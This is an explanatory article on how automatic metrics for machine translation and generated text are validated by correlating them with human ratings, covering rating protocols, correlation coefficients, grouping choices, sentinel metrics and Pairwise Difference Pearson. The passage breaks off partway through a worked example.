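# Segment-level correlation with human ratings as a test of automatic metrics for generated text

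## Metrics, human ratings and correlation coefficients

Segment-level correlation is a way of testing automatic *metrics*, programs that take a translation, a summary or some other generated text and return a number for its quality. Researchers have people rate the same texts, then compute how closely the two sets of scores agree, text by text. The result is a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. Most of the method was developed in machine translation, where the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run a yearly contest for metrics since 2008.

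In this field, a *system* is any model or program that produces text, and a *segment* is one unit of source text, for which every system produces one output. Up to 2024, a WMT segment was usually a single sentence. The segments in the test set of WMT (2026) are passages of several sentences.

### Kinds of metric

The oldest metrics count overlap with a *reference*, a human translation of the same segment. BLEU, from 2002, measures how many of the output's word sequences also occur in the reference and lowers the score if the output is too short. chrF does much the same with sequences of characters, so a wrong word ending lowers the score less.

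Counting word matches takes little computation but can give misleading scores. Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, collected failures from the Chinese–English outputs of WMT 2017. One system, translating a sentence meaning "Lanzmann wrote", left the name in Chinese characters. Sentence-level BLEU gave the output 0.707 out of 1, while human raters put it far below average (−1.245, where 0 is average). A decent paraphrase about two factories closing got only 0.066 because it shared few words with its reference, though the raters placed it above average.

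Embedding metrics are meant to credit words that differ from the reference but have similar meanings. A neural language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that depends on the word's meaning and context, so "plant" and "factory" can have similar embeddings. BERTScore matches words in the output to words in the reference by the similarity of their embeddings. YiSi-1 does the same but gives rare words more weight.

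Trained metrics are fitted to past human ratings. COMET-22 takes the source, the output and the reference as input, and was trained on ratings from earlier WMT campaigns. According to Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, MetricX-25 is based on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 language model and was trained on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023.

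The newest kind of metric is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade text. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) separate prompts that ask for a single score, such as GEMBA-DA, from prompts that ask the model to list errors, which a formula then turns into a score, such as GEMBA-MQM. The prompt is part of the metric. For example, in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) count GPT-4 Turbo grading from 1 to 5 and GPT-4 Turbo grading from 1 to 10 as two metrics.

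BLEU, chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1 need a reference translation. Other metrics, such as COMETKiwi, and most prompted language models compare the output with the source text instead. Researchers call this reference-free scoring *quality estimation*, and it is the only option for a text that nobody has translated yet. Professional translators wrote WMT's 2025 references from scratch. For 2026 the organisers used machine output that people had corrected or a program had selected, so a metric that rewards closeness to the reference may favour systems similar to the one that produced it.

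### How people rate the outputs

WMT has changed how it collects human judgments several times. In its first campaigns, in 2006 and 2007, raters scored adequacy (whether the translation keeps the meaning) and fluency on a five-point scale. From 2008 to 2016, raters ranked several outputs instead.

In *Direct Assessment* (DA), which became the main method in 2017, raters use a slider to score each translation from 0 to 100. One rater may give 70 where another gives 50, so the organisers convert each rater's scores into deviations from that rater's average, then average over several raters. Wei explains that, to decide how many raters a translation needs, the organisers first collected 100 judgements for each of a few translations, then looked for the smallest number of judgements whose average tracked the average of the rest.

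Direct assessment (DA) is fast and crowd workers can do it, but it is less good at telling strong translations apart. In the standardised 0–100 ratings of WMT 2020, one of the three human translations in the English–German set ranked last of ten entries. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators rate the same outputs under a different protocol, and the three human translations ranked in the top three.

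*Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM) is a protocol for human evaluation. A translator marks up to five errors per segment and labels each with a category, such as accuracy or terminology, and a severity. A minor error adds 1 point to the penalty and a major error adds 5, so an output with one major and two minor errors has a penalty of 7. A minor punctuation error adds only 0.1, and a segment too garbled for its errors to be marked gets 25. Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for major errors after trying values from 1 to 10 on resampled data, because it best combined a stable ranking of the systems with the power to tell them apart.

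Some datasets record the penalty as a positive number and others as a negative number, with 0 as the best score in both cases. Anyone who assumes the wrong convention gets a correlation with the wrong sign.

MQM is expensive, and its scores depend on length. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) estimate that rating a segment with MQM can cost up to about ten times as much as with DA. They also point out that a segment with two major errors loses 10 points, and the same text written out twice would lose 20, although the translation is no worse.

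*Error Span Annotation* (ESA) is an alternative to MQM that keeps the error marking but drops the error categories. The rater highlights minor and major errors and then, with the highlights still visible, scores the whole segment from 0 to 100. In one example, a German translation of a sentence about collards, kale and chard turned the chard into lard and the collards into cabbages, and the rater gave it 17. A test of the protocol covered 12 systems and one human translation from WMT 2023. ESA put 74 of the 78 possible pairs of entries in the same order as WMT's existing expert MQM ratings, and a new round of MQM by other professionals did no better. In 2025, WMT used ESA for 14 of its 16 language pairs and MQM for the other two.

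The 2026 protocol is *contrastive ESA*, which shows raters several outputs for the same source on one screen. Raters mark errors as before and score each output in steps of 5, with a description for every score band. For example, 85 to 100 means the output needs little or no proofreading, and 0 to 20 means only a complete retranslation would help. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators rate ten English–Japanese translations of each text, with one, two, three or four shown at a time. Showing three worked best overall. The time per segment fell from 77.8 seconds to 53.7, and the average gap between two raters' scores for the same output fell from 20 points to 17.

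A good translation could make the one beside it look bad, and the study did find a consistent but very small effect of this kind. All of these results come from one language pair. WMT (2026) nevertheless made contrastive ESA, with three outputs on the screen, the human standard for all 21 language pairs of its evaluation task. A 17-point gap between two raters is still wide, and noise of that size limits how closely any metric can agree with one of them.

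### The two score matrices

The human scores for N systems on M segments form an N × M matrix Z, where z_ij is the score for the output of system i on segment j. The metric's scores for the same outputs form a second N × M matrix, X, with entries x_ij. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) define the correlation between a metric and human ratings as a function of these two matrices. The definition applies to translation as well as summarization.

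The matrices usually have far fewer systems than segments. Gao and colleagues give a normal range of a few to a few dozen systems and tens to thousands of segments. The Chinese–English news data of WMT 2023 has 16 systems and 376 segments, or 6,016 outputs. SummEval, a widely used set of rated summaries, has 16 systems and 100 articles.

Filling Z takes the most time. If each of those 6,016 outputs took 53.7 seconds, one rater would need about 90 hours to rate them all once. Organisers therefore leave parts of Z empty. In 2020, WMT's raters covered only some documents for each system, and not the same ones for every system. Lavie and colleagues report that in 2025 a segment was rated for all the selected systems or for none, so the rated columns were complete. X has no such gaps, because metric scores take little effort to compute, but a correlation can use only the cells that also have a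 human score.

### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

A correlation coefficient takes a list of score pairs, each made up of the metric's score and the human score for one output. The list may come from a single column of the matrices, a single row or all the cells together, and that choice changes the result a great deal. The arithmetic is the same in every case. Suppose that five outputs have these scores:

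| Output | Human score | Metric score | Human rank | Metric rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 0.82 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 80 | 0.88 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 75 | 0.70 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 60 | 0.74 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 40 | 0.36 | 5 | 5 |

Pearson's r measures how close the pairs come to lying on a straight line. For n pairs (x_i, z_i) with means x̄ and z̄,

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x})(z_i - \bar{z})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (z_i - \bar{z})^2}}$$

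An output adds to the top of the fraction when its two scores lie on the same side of their averages, and subtracts from it when they lie on opposite sides. The averages in the table are 0.70 for the metric and 70 for the humans. Output A contributes 0.12 × 25 = 3.0, B 1.8, C 0, D −0.4 and E 10.2, which sum to 14.6. The squared deviations sum to 0.164 for the metric and 1,750 for the humans, so r = 14.6 / √(0.164 × 1,750) = 14.6 / 16.94 ≈ 0.86.

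The final division in Pearson's r removes the units, so a metric that runs from 0 to 1 can be compared with ratings from 0 to 100. r is also unaffected by constant error, so a metric that rates every output exactly 20 points too high still has an r of 1.

Spearman's ρ (rho) asks only whether the two sets of scores put the outputs in a similar order. It is Pearson's r computed on the ranks, as *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) explains. When no two outputs share a score, it reduces to

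$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,(d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_n^2)}{n^3 - n}$$

Each d is the difference between an output's human rank and its metric rank. In the table, the two ranks differ by one place for each of the first four outputs and are the same for E, so the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.80.

Kendall's τ (tau) takes the outputs two at a time. If C is the number of pairs that metric and humans put in the same order, and D the number that they put in opposite orders, then

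$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Five outputs make ten pairs. The metric reverses two of them (A and B, C and D) and agrees with the human ratings on the other eight, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60. When scores are tied, the formula needs a correction, and the usual corrected version is called τ-b.

The three coefficients for the same five outputs are 0.86, 0.80 and 0.60. The lowest, τ, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a τ of 0.60 means that eight pairs in ten are in the right order. Its lower value reflects this calculation, not a worse performance by the metric. One metric's τ therefore cannot be meaningfully compared with another metric's r.

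The coefficients are also sensitive to different changes in the scores. If the metric's score for E rises from 0.36 to 0.66, the ranking stays the same, so ρ and τ do not change. Pearson's r drops to 0.75 because the metric's scores no longer reflect how much worse E is than the rest.

### What the comparison is for

*Meta-evaluation* is the evaluation of metrics, and its main purpose is to choose a metric to use in place of human raters. A team that changes its translation system every week cannot commission thousands of ratings each time, but it can score the new outputs with a metric if there is some reason to trust it. Researchers therefore compute a matrix X for each of several metrics, correlate each X with the same human ratings Z, and prefer the metric with the highest correlation.

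The metric that agrees best with the human ratings is then used on systems and texts that were not in the data, on the assumption that the agreement carries over. The choice of metric also depends on the statistic used to measure agreement. Gao and colleagues ranked 32 metrics on SummEval with twelve combinations of grouping and coefficient, and no two gave the same ranking. The rankings differed most when the grouping changed.

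An automatic metric can be useful without replacing human raters. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses a method in which people rate a small sample of segments and the metric scores all of them. The rated sample is used to correct the metric's error in the estimated difference between two systems, so the estimate is unbiased even when the metric is biased. If the unrated segments far outnumber the rated ones, the share of human ratings saved is about the square of the Pearson correlation, across segments, between the two systems' difference in human score and their difference in metric score. A correlation of 0.63 saves roughly 40% of the ratings, and a correlation of −0.63 saves just as many.

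## Which pairs of scores are compared: pooled, within-segment and within-system correlation

The same metric can correlate with human ratings strongly or hardly at all, depending on which scores are compared. Pooled correlation is computed over all outputs at once. Within-segment correlation is computed separately for each segment, over the outputs of different systems, and within-system correlation is computed separately for each system, over its outputs for different segments. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) calls these three options no grouping, group-by-item and group-by-system.

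### The formulas

Let c be any coefficient that takes a list of score pairs, such as Pearson's r or Kendall's τ. The pooled correlation applies it once, to every output in the data:

$$R_{\text{pooled}} = c\big(\{(x_{ij}, z_{ij}) : i = 1,\dots,N,\ j = 1,\dots,M\}\big)$$

A high value means that the metric tends to give higher scores to better outputs, whatever text they translate and whichever system wrote them.

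The within-segment correlation applies c to one column at a time and averages the results:

$$R_{\text{segment}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c\big(\{(x_{ij}, z_{ij}) : i = 1,\dots,N\}\big)$$

Each list now contains translations of a single source text, so a high value means that the metric can distinguish better translations of the same text from worse ones.

The within-system correlation does the same with rows:

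$$R_{\text{system}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(\{(x_{ij}, z_{ij}) : j = 1,\dots,M\}\big)$$

Within-system correlation compares a single system's translations of different texts. A high value means that the metric tends to give higher scores to the texts that the system translated better.

The within-system correlation is easy to confuse with the system-level correlation. To compute the system-level correlation, researchers average each system's scores over all segments and then calculate a single coefficient from the N pairs of averages.

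WMT's 2023 Chinese–English data has 16 systems and 376 segments, so the pooled correlation is one coefficient computed from 6,016 score pairs. The within-segment correlation is an average of 376 coefficients, each computed from 16 pairs, and the within-system correlation is an average of 16 coefficients, each computed from 376 pairs.

If every system gets the same human score on a segment, or the metric gives all the outputs the same score, the denominator of Pearson's r is zero and the correlation is undefined. As Deutsch and colleagues explain, researchers usually drop such segments from the average. Two metrics may therefore have averages taken over different sets of segments. Undefined correlations occur most often within segments, because each segment has only about 15 scores.

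WMT's organisers have mostly used within-segment correlation. They switched to pooled correlation in 2021, and in 2022 they reported both, along with within-system correlation. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports that the common choices by 2024 were pooled Pearson, within-segment Pearson and a within-segment count of the output pairs that the metric orders correctly.

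### A worked example

Suppose systems A, B and C translate the same three segments. Each cell below gives the human score followed by the metric's score.

| System | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 / 88 | 75 / 68 | 55 / 48 | 75 / 68 |
| B | 90 / 90 | 70 / 70 | 50 / 50 | 70 / 70 |
| C | 85 / 92 | 65 / 72 | 45 / 52 | 65 / 72 |

All three systems do well on segment 1, which is easy, and badly on segment 3, which is hard. The human raters prefer A to B and B to C on every segment.

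On segment 1, the human scores are 95, 90 and 85, and the metric's scores are 88, 90 and 92. Each time the human score drops by 5, the metric's score rises by 2, so the points lie on a falling straight line and r = −1. Segments 2 and 3 give the same result, so the within-segment correlation is −1.

In the row for system A, the human scores are 95, 75 and 55 and the metric scores are 88, 68 and 48. Both fall by 20 at each step, so r = +1. Systems B and C also give +1, so the within-system correlation is +1.

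The averages in the last column give the system-level correlation. The human averages are 75, 70 and 65, and the metric's are 68, 70 and 72, so r = −1. A team that used this metric to choose a system would pick C, which the raters rated lowest.

The pooled correlation of all nine outputs is 0.94.

To see where 0.94 comes from, split the top of Pearson's formula into two parts. Write x̄ and z̄ for the overall averages, and x̄_j and z̄_j for the average metric and human scores on segment j. Then

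$$\sum_{i,j}(x_{ij}-\bar{x})(z_{ij}-\bar{z}) = N\sum_{j}(\bar{x}_j-\bar{x})(\bar{z}_j-\bar{z}) + \sum_{i,j}(x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j)(z_{ij}-\bar{z}_j)$$

The first part on the right depends only on how the segments differ from each other. In the example, the human scores and the metric scores both average 90 on segment 1, 70 on segment 2 and 50 on segment 3, so this part is 3 × (20 × 20 + 0 + 20 × 20) = 2,400. The second part depends on how the systems differ within a segment. Each segment contributes 5 × (−2) + 0 + (−5) × 2 = −20, for a total of −60.

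The total is 2,340. The squared deviations add up to 2,550 for the human scores and 2,424 for the metric, so r = 2,340 / √(2,550 × 2,424) ≈ 0.94. The metric gets everything wrong about the systems, but this lowers the total only from 2,400 to 2,340, because the segments differ by up to 40 points and the systems by no more than 10.

This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group reverses when the groups are merged. Here the groups are the segments, and the hidden variable is how hard each segment is to translate.

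Using a rank coefficient reduces the effect but does not remove it. The nine outputs form 36 pairs. The metric wrongly orders all 9 pairs in which both outputs translate the same segment, and correctly orders the 27 pairs in which the segments differ. Pooled Kendall's τ is therefore (27 − 9)/36 = 0.50, although τ within every segment is −1.

Real data sets are much more lopsided. The 6,016 outputs of the 2023 Chinese–English data form about 18.1 million pairs, and only 45,120 of those, about one in 400, are two translations of the same segment. This affects Pearson's r as well. DiIanni and Deutsch prove that the r of a list of scores equals the r of all the pairwise differences between those scores, so a pooled r also depends almost entirely on comparisons between translations of different texts.

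The pooled correlation also doesn't depend on which output belongs to which system. If we relabel the table so that its columns are the systems and its rows are the segments, the pooled r is still 0.94, but the within-segment and system-level correlations are both +1. The metric now always picks the right system.

Two more invented metrics can be compared with the original human ratings. The first gives every translation of a segment the same score. The second orders the systems perfectly on each segment but scores the hard segment highest and the easy one lowest.

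| Metric | Scores for A, B, C on segments 1; 2; 3 | Pooled r | Within-segment r | Within-system r | System-level r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88, 90, 92; 68, 70, 72; 48, 50, 52 | 0.94 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Difficulty only | 90, 90, 90; 70, 70, 70; 50, 50, 50 | 0.97 | undefined | +1 | undefined |
| Reversed difficulty | 55, 50, 45; 75, 70, 65; 95, 90, 85 | −0.88 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The difficulty-only metric has the best pooled correlation of the three, and it could produce its scores without reading a single translation.

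### Sentinel metrics

In 2024 Perrella and colleagues introduced real metrics of that kind, called *sentinel metrics*, which are trained to predict human ratings without information that an ordinary metric would need. They serve as a check on the correlation statistic. If a sentinel ranks well under some way of computing correlation, that method rewards something other than the ability to judge translations.

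WMT's 2024 metrics task included three sentinels, all trained on human ratings from WMT 2017 to 2022. The source sentinel takes only the source text as input, and the reference sentinel takes only the human reference translation. Neither receives the output it scores, so each gives every system the same score on a given segment. The candidate sentinel takes only the output, so it cannot check the output against the source.

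DiIanni and Deutsch scored 26 metrics, sentinels included, on the English–German data from that year, which has MQM ratings. Some of their results were:

| Metric | What it reads | Pooled r (rank) | Within-segment r (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | source, output, reference | 0.311 (9) | 0.381 (4) |
| Source sentinel | source | 0.262 (13) | 0.000 (25) |
| Reference sentinel | reference | 0.246 (15) | 0.000 (25) |
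| COMETKiwi | source, output | 0.229 (16) | 0.244 (17) |
| BERTScore | output, reference | 0.201 (18) | 0.229 (18) |
| BLEU | output, reference | 0.149 (22) | 0.196 (22) |

On pooled correlation, the source sentinel beat twelve real metrics, including BLEU, BERTScore and COMETKiwi. Its 0.262 is also more than half of the best pooled result, 0.459, which came from a trained metric called XCOMET. Within segments both sentinels drop to zero and share last place. (Strictly, a constant list has no correlation at all. The 0.000 counts the undefined value as zero.)

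A program can predict the quality of a translation from the source text alone if it has learned from past ratings which texts tend to be translated badly. Length alone would be somewhat predictive, since MQM penalties tend to grow with it, and a rare idiom or a dense technical sentence would be another clue. None of these clues can help to choose between two translations of the same text.

The pooled correlation of 0.262 is real, and the sentinel's scores do help predict the quality of the outputs. But pooled correlation is misleading as a measure of how well a metric judges translations. COMETKiwi, which judges the output, has a lower pooled correlation than the sentinel, which only estimates how hard the source is to translate.

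The grouping also changes how the real metrics rank. The reference-free metric metametrics_qe ranked fifth on pooled correlation and 19th on within-segment correlation, while PrismRefMedium, which needs a reference, ranked 23rd and tenth. A team choosing between the two would pick a different one depending on which correlation it used.

Comparing outputs within a segment does not expose every metric that ignores part of its input, however. The candidate sentinel, whose score varies from one output to the next, got a within-segment r of 0.298, ahead of COMETKiwi, BERTScore and BLEU. DiIanni and Deutsch suspect that it mostly detects fluency and style problems. It should overrate a translation that reads smoothly but has the wrong meaning.

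### Pooling strong and weak systems

Large differences between systems can inflate a pooled correlation just as large differences between segments can. Haznitrama and Oh (2026) encountered this problem in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* when they tested ten machine interpreters on conversation between Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. The interpreters ranged from older dedicated translation models to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each translated 5,624 lines of dialogue from film and television subtitles.

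The "true" score in this study comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than from human raters. For each line, the model wrote a checklist of yes-or-no criteria, 16 on average. The criteria cover the line's meaning, its tone and purpose, and its social fit, such as the right level of politeness in Korean. The model then judged each translation against the checklist, and the translation's score was the share of criteria it met.

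Haznitrama and Oh correlated these checklist scores with four metrics, COMETKiwi and three based on language models. Within-system correlation fell sharply as the systems got better. Every metric correlated more strongly with the checklist when the systems were pooled than within individual systems. The 95% confidence intervals around the within-system correlations are no wider than ±0.03, so sampling noise cannot explain much of the drop.

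Their explanation is that weak systems produce gross failures, which both a metric and a checklist can spot. A pooled list contains many such failures alongside many good translations, so a metric can achieve a fairly good correlation just by separating the two. Strong systems produce few gross failures, and the metrics mostly miss the subtler faults that remain.

Their figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro's own translations show how weak the link between metric scores and checklist results becomes. Depending on the metric, 10.3% to 12.2% of the translations scored in the top quarter met no more than 60% of their checklist criteria, while 62.0% to 69.6% of those in the bottom quarter met at least 90%. Google Translate's Korean translation of an Indonesian line scored 0.895 on COMETKiwi, also in that metric's top quarter, but met only 2 of its 23 criteria because its tone was too cold for the scene.

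The size of this effect is uncertain. The checklists measure tone and politeness as well as accuracy, while these metrics were built mainly to judge accuracy, so a low correlation may partly reflect that difference. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also one of the ten interpreters. If it is lenient towards its own translations, its scores for them will bunch near the top and correlate less with any metric. However, Haznitrama and Oh compared several judges and checked the scoring against human annotations. The three metrics based on language models also ran on the same model as the judge, which should, if anything, have raised their correlations, yet theirs fell too.

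Even without the checklist, pooling combines differences in scores between systems with differences between texts, and a metric that tracks either can have a higher correlation as a result.

### Matching the grouping to the use

Within-segment correlation suits any task that involves choosing between translations of the same text, such as comparing two systems on a shared test set. Another example is *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, in which a system generates many candidate translations of a sentence and a program keeps the one with the highest average metric score against the other candidates. In both tasks, the translations being compared have the same source text, so it does not matter whether the metric's scores reflect that some texts are harder than others.

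Within-segment correlation is therefore unaffected by errors that shift all of a segment's scores equally. DiIanni and Deutsch showed this by treating the human English–German scores as a perfect metric, then adding a random amount to each segment's scores, the same for every output of that segment. This left the order of the systems on each segment and the gaps between them unchanged. Of the four statistics they tested, only pooled Pearson got worse. This counts against pooling when the goal is to choose between systems, because the altered scores would still lead to the same choices as the human scores.

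Within-segment correlation is noisy because each coefficient is computed from only 15 or so scores, so a single output can change it a lot. The average also weights every segment equally, so a segment with fourteen flawless translations and one with a misplaced comma counts as much as a segment where half the translations are unusable. When DiIanni and Deutsch added random noise to individual scores, pooled Pearson correlation was more robust than within-segment Pearson correlation.

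Within-system correlation suits a team that already runs one system and wants to know which of its outputs to send to a human editor. Each coefficient is computed over many segments, so it is fairly stable. But it does not detect bias toward a particular system. If a metric overrates one system by 20 points on every segment, the within-system correlation is the same as it would be without that bias.

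Within-system correlation also does not guard against sentinels. A source sentinel's scores vary from segment to segment, so they can correlate with quality within a system just as they do in a pooled list. The difficulty-only metric in the example has a within-system r of +1. This is less of a problem when the goal is to find outputs that need editing, because how hard a text is to translate is useful evidence for that.

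Pooled correlation is most appropriate when one threshold must work for every text and every system. WMT added a task of this kind in 2026. Participants had to mark each translation as error-free or not, to find segments that can be published without human work. Teams could enter an ordinary scoring metric by supplying a threshold above which a translation counted as error-free. The organisers compared the resulting labels with labels from human annotation.

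The invented metrics show why within-segment agreement is not enough for deciding which translations to publish. Suppose we publish every translation that scores at least 80. The human scores would select only the three translations of segment 1. The original metric selects the same three, even though its within-segment r is −1. The reversed-difficulty metric has a within-segment r of +1 but selects the three translations of segment 3, which are the worst in the data.

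A threshold only works if a score of 80 means the same thing on every text. The random shifts that DiIanni and Deutsch added to each segment's scores would therefore make a metric less useful in this setting, and a lower pooled Pearson would correctly reflect that.

Pooling also requires human scores to be comparable across source texts. DiIanni and Deutsch object that ratings of translations of different source texts are not strictly comparable, and the objection has some merit. If one rater is stricter than another and they rate different documents, the pooled human scores will partly reflect which rater scored each document. Under MQM, they will also partly reflect text length.

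A pooled correlation is easier to interpret next to the source sentinel's. On the 2024 English–German data, XCOMET reaches 0.459, but the sentinel reaches 0.262 from the source text alone. The part of XCOMET's correlation that comes from reading the translation therefore looks a good deal smaller than 0.459.

Other groupings are possible. For example, Gao and colleagues say they group by system pair when computing the statistic that predicts their saving in human ratings.

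### Screens at WMT 2026

All of these groupings assume that the human scores in a column are comparable because the raters judged translations of the same text. The contrastive protocol that WMT used in 2026 complicates this assumption. Each screen holds only three outputs, so when more than three systems compete, the translations of one segment are spread over several screens.

Zouhar and colleagues tested the protocol by having raters score twelve translations of each document. Ten were different, and two were duplicates used to check consistency. Each screen showed three translations of the whole document, so a document took four screens. Raters scored each segment of each translation separately.

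Scores from different screens are less comparable than scores from the same one. When each screen showed three outputs, two scores for the same translation differed by 10.5 points on average if one rater gave both, and by 17 points if two raters did. If different people rate different screens, a score difference between two outputs in the same column may come as much from the raters as from the translations.

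The statistic WMT chose seems to address this. *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on Tencent's translation models, describes the official segment-level measure as "screen-based" Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP). PDP is a Pearson correlation of score differences between outputs for the same segment, computed over all segments at once. The report calls the system-level measure "source-based".

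*Hy-MT3* gives no formula for the screen-based version. Judging from the label and the rating procedure, it seems to take a difference between two outputs only if they translate the same segment and appeared on the same screen, so that one rater scored both with each in view. The contrast with "source-based" fits this reading, because grouping by source would put all translations of a segment together, whichever screen they appeared on.

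If the reading is right, comparing only translations shown on the same screen discards most of the possible pairs. Twelve translations of a segment form 66 pairs, and four screens of three contain only 12 of them, or 18%. The remaining pairs should be the more reliable part of the human data, though translations on the same screen may slightly influence each other's scores.

The organisers combined screens with PDP rather than averaging separate coefficients because the three score pairs from one screen are far too few for a correlation. If the metric and human scores were unrelated and normally distributed, three pairs would still give an r beyond ±0.9 about 29% of the time. PDP avoids this by pooling the differences from all the screens before computing the correlation.

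Zheng, Li and colleagues quote segment-level results from the WMT findings, averaged over eight language pairs. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a general-purpose language model, ranked first with a screen-based PDP of 0.736, while COMET-22 scored 0.610 and chrF 0.601. On the 2024 English–German data, DiIanni and Deutsch computed PDP without reference to screens, and COMET-22 scored 0.322 and chrF 0.192.

The higher figures and the closing of the gap between the two metrics cannot be attributed to the new grouping, because other things also changed between the two years. The language pairs were different, the human scores came from contrastive ESA instead of MQM, and the references were no longer human translations, which could easily favour a character-matching metric such as chrF.

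## Linear and rank correlation: outliers, scale and score differences

The choice of correlation coefficient determines how much a large disagreement between metric and humans counts compared with a small one. Pearson's r uses the size of the differences between scores, so a few extreme scores can determine the result. Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ use only ranks, so no single score can change them much, but they treat a trivial difference between two translations the same as a serious one.

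### Size and order

Suppose five systems translate the same segment and a human rater gives each translation an MQM penalty, written as a negative number. Two invented metrics score the same translations.

| Output | Human | Top two swapped | Bottom two swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| D | −6 | −6 | −25 |
| E | −25 | −25 | −6 |
| Pearson's r | | 0.998 | 0.13 |
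| Spearman's ρ | | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Kendall's τ | | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The metric that swaps the top two ranks a translation with a single minor error above a flawless one. The metric that swaps the bottom two ranks a garbled output above one with a major and a minor error. Each reverses one pair out of ten, so their rank coefficients are the same. Pearson's r puts them at opposite ends because the human scores differ by 1 point in the first pair and 19 in the second.

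Pearson's preference makes sense for a team that averages scores over a test set to compare systems, since a 19-point mistake moves an average much more than a 1-point mistake. It makes less sense for a team that only wants the best of the five translations. The metric with an r of 0.998 would pick B, while the metric with an r of 0.13 would correctly pick A. (The cost of picking B is one minor error.)

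### One flawed output among perfect ones

Pearson's r depends on the size of score differences, but within a single segment it can fail to reflect how serious an error is. DiIanni and Deutsch point to segments where every translation is perfect except one with an insignificant error. With fewer than 30 outputs per segment, as is usual at WMT, that small error becomes an extreme outlier.

Let n systems translate a segment, and let the human score be 0 for every output except output k, which loses a points. Pearson's formula then reduces to

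$$r = \frac{\bar{x} - x_k}{\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2}}$$

The penalty a cancels, so the result is the same whether output k lost 0.1 points for a comma or 25 points for gibberish. It depends on how far the metric's score for output k falls below the metric's average.

In an example with 15 outputs, 14 are perfect and one is flawed. The metric gives seven of the perfect outputs 0.80 and the other seven 0.84. The table shows how the linear and rank correlations change with the metric's score for the flawed output.

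| Metric's score for the flawed output | Pearson's r |
|---|---|
| 0.86 | −0.46 |
| 0.82 | 0 |
| 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 0.20 | 0.99 |

If the flaw is a misplaced comma, a score of 0.82 is reasonable and 0.20 is far too low, yet 0.20 produces a nearly perfect correlation. The within-segment average then gives this segment as much weight as any other.

Pooling the outputs makes the comma matter less, because the list now includes much worse translations. The worst of them have a large influence on Pearson's r, because its formula squares each distance from the average. One output 22 points below the average contributes as much to the sum of squares as 121 outputs that are 2 points away. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that a single very weak system can likewise distort the system-level r.

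### Pearson's r as a correlation of differences

DiIanni and Deutsch designed a statistic that uses the size of score differences between outputs for the same segment and is computed over all segments together. It relies on their result that replacing raw scores with all their pairwise differences leaves Pearson's r unchanged.

To see why, take n score pairs and write x′ and z′ for the distance of each score from its own average. The averages cancel in a difference, so x_i − x_k = x′_i − x′_k. Multiplying out and adding over every ordered pair gives

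$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(x_i - x_k)(z_i - z_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(x'_i - x'_k)(z'_i - z'_k) = 2n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x'_i z'_i$$

The mixed products, such as x′_i z′_k, sum to zero because deviations from a mean sum to zero. Replacing z with x gives 2n times the sum of the metric's squared deviations, and replacing x with z gives the same multiple for the human scores. Every difference appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the differences average zero and Pearson's formula has no mean to subtract. The numerator and denominator are therefore both 2n times their values for the raw scores, and r does not change.

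*Pairwise Difference Pearson* (PDP) is what remains of a pooled r after removing the pairs of outputs that translate different texts:

$$\text{PDP} = \frac{\sum_{j}\sum_{i,k}(x_{ij}-x_{kj})(z_{ij}-z_{kj})}{\sqrt{\sum_{j}\sum_{i,k}(x_{ij}-x_{kj})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{j}\sum_{i,k}(z_{ij}-z_{kj})^2}}$$

Here j runs over segments, and i and k run over systems.

### PDP step by step

Suppose systems A, B and C translate two segments. On the first, the human scores are 0, 0 and −1, and the metric scores are 90, 88 and 92. On the second, the human scores are 0, −5 and −25, and the metric scores are 90, 80 and 50.

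The calculation starts with the differences between outputs for the same segment.

| Segment | Pair | Human difference | Metric difference | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A − B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | A − C | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | B − C | 1 | −4 | −4 |
| 2 | A − B | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | A − C | 25 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 2 | B − C | 20 | 30 | 600 |

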